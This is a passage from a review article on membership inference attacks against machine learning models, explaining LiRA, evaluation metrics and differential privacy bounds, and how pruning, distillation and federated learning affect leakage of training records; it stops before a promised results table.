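# Membership inference across training pipelines: pruning, knowledge distillation and federated learning

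## Membership inference and the three training pipelines

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the record, such as a photograph, a purchase history or a patient's chart, and has some kind of access to the model, called the target model. Researchers study these attacks as a threat and also use them to measure how much a model retains about individual records, because an attacker can only pick out members if the model has retained something about them.

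Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics about a set of genomes could reveal one person's presence in the set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the attack to machine learning.

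A correct guess does harm when the dataset is sensitive. For example, to choose drug doses for patients with one disease, a hospital might train a model on those patients' records. Anyone who learns that a patient's chart was in the training data then learns that the patient has the disease. According to Hu and colleagues, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats such an inference as a breach of confidentiality, and some scholars think these attacks make it more likely that a model will itself count as personal data under European law.

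Membership inference concerns only the extra risk that a person takes on by letting their record into the training set. A model can also reveal things about people outside that set. If it learns a link between a visible trait and a genetic risk, anyone can apply that link to a stranger whose data nobody collected. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this, because useful models generalise.

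Most of the basic research assumes that one organisation trains a model once and then answers queries with it. Many models are instead produced through pruning, knowledge distillation or federated learning. Pruning deletes some of a model's weights so that it can run on a small device. Distillation trains a second model to copy the first model's predictions. In federated learning, many parties train one model jointly while each keeps its own data. Each pipeline changes how often training uses the private records and what an outsider can observe, and the success of an attack depends on both.

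### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Formally, the attacker chooses between two hypotheses about a record $x$ and a training set $D$, which *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) writes as

$$H_0: x \notin D \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: x \in D.$$

A true positive is a member that the attack labels a member, and a false positive is a non-member that it labels a member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must guess whether the record was used in training.

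An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the weights, and so can compute gradients, which show how far and in which direction each weight would have to move to fit a given record better. Training pushes the gradients of members towards zero, so gradients can help identify them. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used this to attack a publicly available model for CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes. Their white-box attack guessed right 74.3% of the time, against 54.5% for a black-box attack. It is less clear how much the weights add today, because the 2018 comparison predates the strongest black-box attacks, and Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, judge black-box attacks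 to be nearly as effective as white-box ones.

The simplest attack, the loss-threshold attack, uses only the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier, the loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a confidence of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training lowers the loss on members directly but on other records only through generalisation, so members tend to have lower losses. The attack therefore classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a fixed value.

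In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) linked membership inference to overfitting. They defined an attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and proved that a simple loss-based attacker's advantage is proportional to the gap between the model's average loss on new records and its average loss on training records. If the loss only counts mistakes, the advantage equals the gap. For example, a classifier that gets every training record and 90% of new records right gives this attacker an advantage of 0.1, or 55% correct guesses. They also proved that a model can generalise well and still leak information about which records it was trained on.

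A single threshold doesn't account for how hard each record is to classify. Almost any competent model will classify a clear photograph of a ship with high confidence, whether or not it was trained on that photograph. Carlini and colleagues tested the loss-threshold attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

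An attacker can use shadow models to learn from examples how a model's predictions differ between members and non-members of its training set. In the version that Shokri and colleagues introduced, the attacker gathers or synthesises data resembling the target's training data, then trains several shadow models on parts of it, imitating the target's training as closely as possible. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can query it on both members and non-members and label the predictions "in" or "out". They then train a classifier for each class of the original task to tell the two groups apart. To test a record, the attacker queries the target on it and feeds the prediction to the classifier for that record's class. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's commercial service and 74% on Amazon's.

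This still does not ask how hard the individual record is. As *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes the field, most attacks compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and the great improvement came from fitting the threshold to each record. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, of Carlini and colleagues does so in five steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of suitable data, so that half of them train on the record in question and half do not.
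2. Query each shadow model on the record, take its confidence $p$ in the correct class, and convert it to the score $\log(p/(1-p))$. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1; these scores follow roughly a normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores from models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the scores from models that did not, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
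4. Query the target model on the record, convert its confidence to a score $s$, and divide the height of the first curve at $s$ by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

5. Call the record a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, which the attacker sets according to how many false positives are tolerable.

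LiRA thresholds a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that test finds the most true positives of any test with a given false positive rate. The lemma applies to the exact likelihood of the whole model under each hypothesis, which nobody can compute. LiRA uses one score and two fitted curves instead, so it follows the reasoning behind the optimal test but has not been proven optimal itself.

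The attack takes a lot of computation, but less than it might seem, because the same shadow models can be used for every record in a pool if each record appears in a random half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets. An offline variant needs less computation because it uses only models that weren't trained on the record, and it flags a score that would be surprisingly high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found that this variant lost at most a fifth of the true positives at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much bigger loss when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where the offline version identified 3.3% of members and the full version 10.3%.

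### Accuracy, AUC and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate

To illustrate the usual measures of success, suppose that non-members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that members' scores follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. On LiRA's scale, a score of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence in the correct class, and a score of 4 to 98%.

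Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members. The best threshold here is 3, midway between the means, and gives 84%. No other rule based on this score alone can do better. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*: the lowest possible error is half of one minus the total variation distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap.

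AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In the example it is 0.92.

The remaining measure starts from the accusation. Let the attacker wrongly accuse only one non-member in a thousand. The threshold then has to rise to 5.09, and only 13.8% of members score above it. Moving the members' mean by one in either direction changes the three measures very unequally:

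| Members' mean score | Best accuracy | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.92 | 13.8% |
| 5 | 93% | 0.98 | 46% |

Between the top row and the bottom row accuracy rises by about a third, while the share of members found rises roughly twenty-five-fold.

Carlini and colleagues argue that the last column is the one that matters for privacy. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right with probability 50.05% on any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first does anyone real harm. Real attacks can also have similar accuracy but differ sharply at low false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, the loss-threshold attack reached 59.4% accuracy and LiRA reached 63.8%, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold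 attack found practically no members and LiRA found 8.4% of them.

When members are rare, many accusations can be wrong even at a low false positive rate. In the example with a members' mean of 4 and a threshold of 5.09, more than 99% of accusations are correct if half the candidates are members, but only 58% are correct if one candidate in a hundred is a member. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this with trained models, setting LiRA's threshold from shadow models alone because an outside attacker has no labelled members of the target to calibrate on. When 1% of candidates were members, about two thirds of the accusations against a well-regularised CIFAR-10 model were correct on average, though this varied widely from model to model.

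In the same experiments, the attack found 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 models trained much as in the original LiRA work. Stronger measures against overfitting (more varied data augmentation, dropout and heavier weight decay) reduced this to 2.7%. Starting from a model pretrained on another large image collection reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose in both cases. A high leakage figure may therefore be due as much to careless training of the target model as to the step being studied.

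All of these measures require members and non-members to come from the same distribution. If an evaluator took the members from one hospital and the non-members from another, a program that never queried the model could separate the two groups by the make of the scanner. The evaluator would then record a high attack accuracy that had nothing to do with the model. Yeom and colleagues rule this out by drawing both kinds of record from one distribution, so that only access to the model can give the attacker an advantage. Nasr and colleagues build the same condition into their definition of leakage, which covers only what an attacker could not infer from other models trained on other data from the same distribution. The condition is easy to break in federated learning, because one participant's data may be quite unlike another's.

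### Where each pipeline uses private data

Pruning usually has three stages, which *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022) describes as train, prune and fine-tune. The developer first trains a large network with weights $W$ on the private data. The developer then removes the weights that seem to matter least, often the smallest ones, or whole filters (groups of weights that work as a unit). Pruning multiplies $W$ by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, and the sparsity is the share of zeros. Removing weights by size doesn't use the data again, but a rule that measured each weight's usefulness on training records would. Accuracy drops, so the developer retrains the surviving weights, normally on the original training set. The developer therefore normally trains on the private records twice, and the second use is a main suspected cause when pruned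 models leak more. In Yuan and Zhang's setting, the public can query the pruned model and see its confidences, while the original stays private. If the pruned model ships inside a device, the device's owner may be able to read the surviving weights and see which ones the developer removed.

*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form of distillation. The developer trains a teacher model on one dataset, the teacher set, then runs it on a second, the student set, and records its predicted probabilities for every class. The student model trains on the student set with these probabilities as labels. A temperature setting can flatten the probabilities by dividing the teacher's raw outputs before they are converted. With raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes, a temperature of 1 gives 87%, 12% and 2%, while a temperature of 4 gives 51%,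 31% and 19%, which gives the student more information about the teacher's predictions for unlikely classes. If only the teacher set is private, the pipeline uses private data only to train the teacher, and that data affects the student only through the teacher's predictions. If the student set is private, the pipeline uses its records twice, when the teacher labels them and when the student trains on them. Some developers use one dataset for both roles, so the student trains directly on the teacher's training records. The public typically sees only the student, but the paper's central finding is that the student can still reveal information about the teacher's training records.

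In federated learning the data stay where they are and the model travels. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. In each round a server picks a random fraction of the clients (phones, say, or hospitals) and sends them the current global weights $w_t$. Each client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ records for one or more passes and returns its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$, its update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

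$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

where $n$ is the total number of records. Then the next round begins. Private data enter in every round in which a client takes part. A client with 600 records that makes five passes per round and joins 50 rounds uses each record 250 times. The server sees every participating client's update, the clients see a succession of global models, and outsiders may see only the finished one. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, stress how different this makes the attacker. Against a conventionally trained model the attacker is usually a customer who arrives after training; here the attacker is often an insider who watches the model take shape and can tamper with it along the way.

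McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never contain more information than the client's raw data, but they also give a case in which an update reveals every word a user has typed. The limit is real but offers little reassurance, because the raw data are what the client wants to protect.

### The post-processing rule

Post-processing turns a finished model into something else without going back to the private data. An attacker with full access to the original model, including its weights, could carry out the same step and then attack the result, so no attack on the result can beat the best attack on the original at any false positive rate. This follows from a general principle called the data processing inequality. Jagielski and colleagues apply it to distillation, where the student is a post-processing of the teacher if the student set is separate from the private records. The best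 attack on the student is then no stronger than the best attack on the teacher.

Both conditions matter, that the attacker is the best possible one and that it has the whole model. If a company answered queries to its original model with only class labels and then published all the weights of a pruned copy, outsiders would gain a great deal of information, although the pruning itself added none. Most attackers are also weaker than the best possible one, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student may make the information in the teacher's answers easier to discover.

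Yeom and colleagues constructed an extreme case of a membership signal that is present but hard to find. For every real record, their training algorithm adds artificial points to the training set, computed from the record and a secret key. The resulting network behaves normally on ordinary inputs. Only someone with the key knows which artificial points to query, and those queries reveal membership almost perfectly. If a later step used the key and published the answers, even the weakest attacker would have the full signal, although that step never used the training data.

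The rule covers only part of each pipeline. In pruning, it covers the deletion of weights when the criterion depends only on the weights, but not the retraining that follows. In distillation, it covers the teacher's records when the student set is separate from them, but it does not protect the student set. In federated learning, it covers the server's averaging, so a client who only observes the global model cannot learn more about another client's records than a server that has the same background knowledge and sees each update. It does not cover local training, which uses the data again each time.

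### Differential privacy and its limit on attacks

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the training procedure, and it holds whatever attack anyone later invents. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. Take any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ by the presence of a single record. Write $P_d(S)$ for the probability that a randomised training procedure, run on $d$, produces a result in the set $S$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every choice of $S$,

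$$P_d(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P_{d'}(S) + \delta.$$

A small epsilon means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. Delta allows for a small failure of that guarantee and should be less than one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let $S$ be the set of trained models on which a given attack would call the record a member. If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in $S$ is the attack's true positive rate; if it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. Hence

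$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible delta, an epsilon of 1 caps the true positive rate at 0.27%, and an epsilon of 4 caps it at 5.5%. At an epsilon of 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit, and applying the definition to the "non-member" verdicts gives a cap of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful. Yeom and colleagues proved that when delta is zero, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. This bound has no effect once epsilon passes 0.69, so the bound at a fixed low false positive rate is more informative.

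Attacks can fail even when the bound is loose. The guarantee of Abadi and colleagues covers an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the full training procedure and may even control all the other training records. Few real attackers have nearly that much knowledge or control. Training with an epsilon of 8 may well defeat every attack anyone has tried, but the evidence has to come from experiments because the theorem does not guarantee it.

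The usual way to train a network under differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. At each step, the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues draws a random group of records and computes a gradient for each one. It clips the gradients to a maximum length $C$, scaling longer ones down to $C$ and leaving shorter ones unchanged. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, divides by the group size and moves the weights. Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most $C$, and the noise obscures a shift of that size. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that once the noisy gradient is private, applying it to the model causes no further privacy loss, which follows from the post-processing rule.

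Every step uses some of the data again, though, so the privacy loss accumulates and has to be tracked. The method used to calculate the total can greatly change the resulting guarantee. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps, each on 1% of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The best general theorem available at the time gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same run with the same noise. For an attacker working at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the bound above puts no useful cap on the true positive rate with the first epsilon and a cap of about 0.35% with the second, although the trained model is the same.

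The protective noise also reduces accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that DP-SGD often degrades performance significantly and is very sensitive to its settings, including the clipping length, the amount of noise, the learning rate and the batch size. Jebreel and Sánchez consider a privacy budget meaningful only at an epsilon of 1 or below. They also point to the method's heavy computation, and think these drawbacks have kept it out of many deployed systems.

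## Why pruning followed by retraining can increase leakage

### A second use of the private data

Yuan and Zhang write the original network as $f(x; W)$, where $x$ is an input. Pruning gives $f(x; M \odot W)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own entry in the mask $M$. Retraining for $N$ passes over the training set then adjusts the surviving weights and produces the model that the developer releases:

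$$f(x; W) \;\to\; f(x; M \odot W) \;\to\; f(x; M \odot W^N).$$

When the mask depends only on the weights, the post-processing rule covers pruning but not retraining, which uses the training data again. An attack on the released model can therefore do better than the best attack on the original.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on the same distinction. If a developer trains $W$ with DP-SGD, prunes it, and then retrains it without DP-SGD, the guarantee still holds for $W$ but not for the released model. Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Model Compression*, therefore use DP-SGD in every round of training and divide one privacy budget equally among the rounds. They started from BERT, a language model pretrained on public text, and fine-tuned it on data they treated as private. After each round they removed the smallest weights and reset the rest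 to their public starting values. The reset undoes the fine-tuning of the surviving weights, but the network still depends on the private data, because the fine-tuning determined which weights were removed. With half its weights removed, the model averaged 83.5% accuracy on four language tasks, against 85.2% for the full model, both with epsilon below 4.25.

### The confidence gap and the sensitivity gap

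Retraining helps an attacker only if it makes the model behave differently on members and non-members. Yuan and Zhang measure the difference in two ways. Write $f_p$ for the pruned and retrained model and $f_p^{y}(x)$ for its confidence in the correct class $y$. The confidence gap is the average of this confidence over the training set minus its average over a test set:

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{\text{train}}} f_p^{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{\text{test}}} f_p^{y_i}(x_i).$$

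The second measure is sensitivity, which is how far the outputs move when someone adds a little random noise to the input:

$$PS(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f_p(x+\eta\,\delta_i)-f_p(x)|}{\eta}.$$

Here each $\delta_i$ is a fresh draw of normal noise and $\eta$ sets its size. If noise of size 0.01 moves a confidence from 0.95 to 0.93, that draw contributes 0.02/0.01, or 2. The sensitivity gap is the same difference of averages as before, with sensitivity for the correct class in place of confidence. Sensitivity roughly measures how steep the model's output is around a record. An attacker with black-box access can't compute this steepness directly but can estimate it from a few queries. Yuan and Zhang use ten draws of noise, so testing one record takes eleven queries.

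They illustrate both gaps with a DenseNet121, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. After they removed 70% of its weights and retrained it, both gaps were wider than in the original network. The gaps also varied a lot between classes.

### SAMIA, an attack on pruned models

When the gaps vary between classes, a single confidence threshold works badly. Suppose a pruned network gives non-members an average confidence of 0.95 if they are ships and 0.70 if they are cats, while members of both classes average 0.98. A ship with a confidence of 0.93 is then probably a non-member, while a cat with the same confidence is probably a member. Yuan and Zhang's self-attention membership inference attack (SAMIA) learns how to interpret confidence for each class.

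SAMIA uses shadow models, as the attack of Shokri and colleagues does, but the attacker also prunes and retrains all five so that they go through the same steps as the target. The attacker then trains another network, the attack model, to tell members from non-members using a shadow model's confidences, its sensitivities and the record's true class.

SAMIA's attack model uses self-attention to relate the true class to the confidences and sensitivities, so the weight given to each number can depend on the class. This has roughly the effect of a separate threshold for every class. Most of the simpler attacks in Yuan and Zhang's comparison already used class-specific thresholds, so SAMIA mainly adds the sensitivities and a more flexible way of combining the inputs.

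While Yuan and Zhang's attacker can query only the pruned model, *CompLeak* (2025) considers the case where users can choose among several compressed versions of a model, including quantised ones that store each weight at lower precision.

### Results on 255 pruned models

Yuan and Zhang used seven datasets. Four contain images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and tissue samples from colorectal cancer (CHMNIST). The other three hold hospital discharges in Texas, location check-ins and shoppers' purchases. The researchers trained three standard architectures on the images (ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121) and a small fully connected network on the other records. They compared four ways of pruning:

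- L1 unstructured pruning removes the individual weights with the smallest absolute values.
- L1 structured pruning removes whole filters, choosing those with the smallest absolute values.
- L2 structured pruning also removes whole filters, but ranks them by the square root of the sum of their squared weights.
- Network slimming removes whole channels (a channel is the output of one filter), choosing those with the smallest scaling factors, which the network learns during training.

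Pruning the image networks at five sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9 produced 240 models. The other 15 came from the fully connected networks, which have no filters, so only unstructured pruning applied to them.

When a pruned model had about the same test accuracy as the original, the attack was usually more accurate on the pruned model, and at low sparsity it always was. Heavier pruning could lower both test accuracy and attack accuracy, but in most cases the attack was still more accurate on the pruned model than on the original, even when the pruned model had lower test accuracy.

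At similar test accuracy, attack accuracy was highest for L1 unstructured pruning and network slimming and lowest for L1 structured pruning, though even L1 structured pruning sometimes leaked more than the original model. Yuan and Zhang suggest that structured pruning leaks less because removing whole filters restricts what the network can learn during retraining. This can't be the full explanation, because network slimming also removes whole units and had some of the highest attack accuracy.

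Attack accuracy rose with the confidence gap, the sensitivity gap and the difference between training and test accuracy. The confidence gap mattered most, but the sensitivity gap also seemed to contribute for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. L1 unstructured pruning left that model's confidence gap close to the original's but widened its sensitivity gap, and attack accuracy went up.

An attacker may not know how the developer pruned the model. To test how this affects the attack, Yuan and Zhang picked the pruning method and sparsity at random, separately for the target and the shadow models, and repeated the attack 20 times for each image network. The table gives the average drop in attack accuracy as a share of the accuracy with full knowledge.

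| Dataset | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.77% | 1.63% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.41% | 6.90% | 2.43% |
| SVHN | 0.60% | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| CHMNIST | 0.78% | 0.52% | −0.58% |

A loss of 26.83% would take an attack from 80% accuracy to about 59%. Yuan and Zhang attribute the large loss on VGG16 to poor shadow models. When they applied L1 structured pruning or network slimming to this network at sparsities of 0.7 to 0.9, attack accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, and an attack model can't learn much from shadow models with so little membership signal. An attacker could avoid some of this loss by testing each shadow model against the others and keeping the one that works best. The tiny losses in the lower rows don't prove that the attack was strong, because an attack that starts near 50% has little accuracy to lose.

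### Weaknesses in the comparison

Yuan and Zhang's main comparison changes the attack as well as the model. They attacked the pruned models with SAMIA but the originals with a simpler method, which only checks whether the confidence in the correct class passes a threshold for that class. A better attack would find more members in almost any model, so some of the measured increase may be due to SAMIA. They also plot the simpler attack on both pruned and original models for several networks, which is a fairer test, but they don't quantify the difference.

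Another of their results suggests that SAMIA doesn't account for all of the extra leakage. On models pruned to a sparsity of 0.5, it did no better than older attacks, yet these were the models that always leaked more than the originals. This evidence is only indirect, because the older attacks that matched SAMIA may not have included the simple threshold attack.

The study also ran each setting only once because of the computation required, and Yuan and Zhang warn that results may vary with the random starting weights and the shuffling of the data. Their main measure is average attack accuracy, which gives little idea of how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives. The training sets were small too, with about 13,500 images for each CIFAR-10 network after the splits instead of the usual 50,000. Networks tend to overfit more on less data, so the attack accuracies are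 probably higher than they would be with the full set, even though every model had early stopping and weight decay as basic protection.

Gonon, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can sparsity improve the privacy of neural networks?*, raise another objection. In Yuan and Zhang's main charts, most of the pruned models that leaked more than the originals were also more accurate at their task. The extra leakage may therefore have accompanied the higher accuracy and had little to do with sparsity. A few models leaked more without being more accurate, but without standard deviations it is unclear whether those differences exceed chance.

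This is a good reason to doubt that sparsity itself causes leakage. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether the pruned model is riskier to release, because retraining produces both the accuracy and the leakage. Jebreel and Sánchez showed with better-regularised models that accuracy doesn't have to bring leakage.

### Pruning and retraining measured separately

A cleaner test uses the same attack throughout and measures leakage after each step. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) did this in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, which introduced the Gecko training method. Their three datasets contained small images of clothing, location check-ins and purchases. They pruned by setting every weight between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ to zero, and raised $\tau$ step by step to prune more. Their attack classified a record as a member if the model's highest confidence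 exceeded a threshold.

Pruning alone lowered attack accuracy. As $\tau$ rose, the network did worse on both training and test records, and the gap between the two shrank, which gave the attacker less information to use. After retraining, however, the attack was much more accurate than on the unpruned original for moderate values of $\tau$. Attack accuracy started to fall again only with severe pruning, beyond a $\tau$ of about 1.5 to 1.75, where the network's accuracy on training and test records also fell.

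This is better evidence for the effect of retraining than the larger study, because the attack stays the same. But it relies on average accuracy and a weak attack, so it can't show what happened to the most exposed records.

Some newer evidence suggests that removing parts of a network can reduce leakage. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a language model, after fine-tuning it on private text. Randomly removing 0.8% to 3.2% of its neurons reduced the AUC of a loss-based attack from 0.899 to between 0.786 and 0.867.

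Duddu and colleagues think retraining increases leakage because fewer weights have to hold the same information, so each weight holds more of it. Their tests of small architectures are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. SqueezeNet takes up 5 MB and AlexNet 240 MB, but their accuracies on new CIFAR-10 images were similar, at 81.9% and 80.3%. The attack reached only 53.1% on SqueezeNet, compared with 60.4% on AlexNet. AlexNet fitted its training images much more closely, classifying 97.9% of them correctly, compared with 88.2% for SqueezeNet. The two networks differ in more than size, but having few weights clearly doesn't cause high leakage by itself. A close fit to the training records seems more important, and restoring that fit is much of what retraining does.

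The extra training alone may explain the increase. Yuan and Zhang, like Duddu and colleagues, compare the retrained network with the original, unpruned network, so the retrained network has both fewer weights and more training. To separate the effects of pruning and extra training, a researcher could train an unpruned copy of the original for the same number of additional passes and attack that copy as well.

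### Repeated rounds of pruning

Developers often prune in several rounds, because removing a few weights at a time and retraining after each removal preserves accuracy better than removing them all at once. If retraining increases leakage, more rounds should increase it further. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks*.

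To reach a final sparsity $v$ in $r$ rounds, they removed a share $1-(1-v)^{1/r}$ of the remaining weights in each round, or about 17% for a sparsity of 60% in five rounds. Each round allowed up to 21 passes over the training data, so five rounds could add up to 105 passes to the original 100, although early stopping could reduce this number. They ran eight black-box attacks on four combinations of dataset and network, and found higher attack accuracy after five rounds than after one. They also ran LiRA on models trained for different numbers of passes, up to 600. The share of members it identified at a false positive rate of 1% increased with the number of passes, which supports the idea that repeated use of the data is enough to increase leakage.

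Some of their accuracy figures look more alarming than they are. The split they describe for their CIFAR-10 experiments gives about 22,500 members and 8,250 non-members, so an attack that called every record a member would be right 73.2% of the time. Several of the learned attacks score exactly this on heavily defended models. SAMIA's 80.2% on a pruned ResNet18 is therefore about 7 points above the baseline, not the 30 points it would be if the baseline were 50%. The simple threshold attack scored 67.0% on the same model, but its scores on the best-defended models approach 50%, which suggests that the researchers weighted members and non-members equally for that attack. The two figures therefore can't be compared directly. The comparison between one round and five is safer, provided the split was the same for both.

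Gonon and colleagues also pruned in rounds, but their results suggest the opposite. *Sparsity can improve privacy of neural networks* (Gonon, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, describes the experiment in more detail. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, then pruned it 24 times, each time removing a fifth of the remaining weights and retraining for 300 passes. Before each removal, they restored the weights that had done best on held-out images, which undoes some of the late overfitting. They applied the same kind of attack to the full and pruned networks, using the predictions, the class and a sensitivity measure much like SAMIA's, and averaged the results over three experiments.

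Above about 83% sparsity, both leakage and the network's accuracy fell by more than the spread between runs. Below that, leakage differed clearly from the unpruned network's at only two sparsity levels, about 49% and 59%. Leakage therefore did not rise steadily over thousands of further passes through the data, as it would have if repeated use were the only factor.

The size of the networks may explain much of the disagreement. Gonon and colleagues note that Yuan and Zhang's network had about 40 times as many weights as their ResNet-20. After losing 90% of its weights, such a network would still have around four times as many as the unpruned ResNet-20. It could therefore still fit its training records closely at sparsities where the smaller network could not. In a single experiment, Duddu and colleagues found that leakage was above the baseline after moderate pruning and fell once pruning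 became severe. The same sparsity, such as 80%, may thus increase leakage in one network and reduce it in another.

Almost all of these results concern average accuracy. Shang and colleagues also ran LiRA, with 16 shadow models, on networks they had pruned in five rounds and protected only with early stopping and weight decay. At a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA found 14.0% of members for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 51.4% for a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 and 48.3% for the network trained on location check-ins. A separate analysis grouped records by memorisation score, which estimates how much more likely a model is to classify a record correctly if it trained on that record. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 14.3% of high-scoring members and 6.4% of low-scoring ones. Unusual records tend to have high scores, so pruned models seem to expose them more than averages suggest.

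These figures show that an attacker can identify many members of a pruned network's training set with few false positives, but not whether pruning increased the leakage, because Shang and colleagues report no LiRA results for the same networks before pruning. Measuring the effect of pruning would take repeated runs. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change considerably from one run to the next, although its ranking of records by risk is more stable. A difference between a single pruned network and a single original could therefore be due entirely to randomness in training.

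## Pruning used to reduce leakage

A network with far more weights than its task needs can fit each training record individually, and membership inference exploits that fit. Pruning should therefore reduce leakage by leaving the network less room to memorise. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists weight pruning as a defence against membership inference because it reduces overfitting.

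### MIA-Pruning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, made the early case with a method they call MIA-Pruning. They model the attacker as a classifier $f_A$ that takes a record, its true class and the target's prediction, and returns the probability that the record is a member. The attacker's gain is

$$G(f_A) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{members}}[\log f_A] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-members}}[\log(1-f_A)],$$

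and the best possible attacker of this kind reaches

$$G^* = -\log 4 + 2\,JS(p_{\text{in}} \,\|\, p_{\text{out}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the distributions of the target's predictions on members and non-members, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical, in which case the attacker can do no better than random guessing.

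Any change that brings the two distributions together is therefore a defence, but Wang and colleagues rely on intuition to claim that pruning does this. Their main theorem, which concerns accuracy, shows that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network. Such an approximation doesn't help privacy, because a subnetwork with nearly the same outputs as a leaky network would leak nearly as much to a black-box attacker.

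In the experiments, each network trained for 200 passes over the data, then continued training on the same data while the smallest weights in each layer were driven to zero. This removed 90% to 94% of the weights on the smaller datasets and about 70% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares the results with ordinary training.

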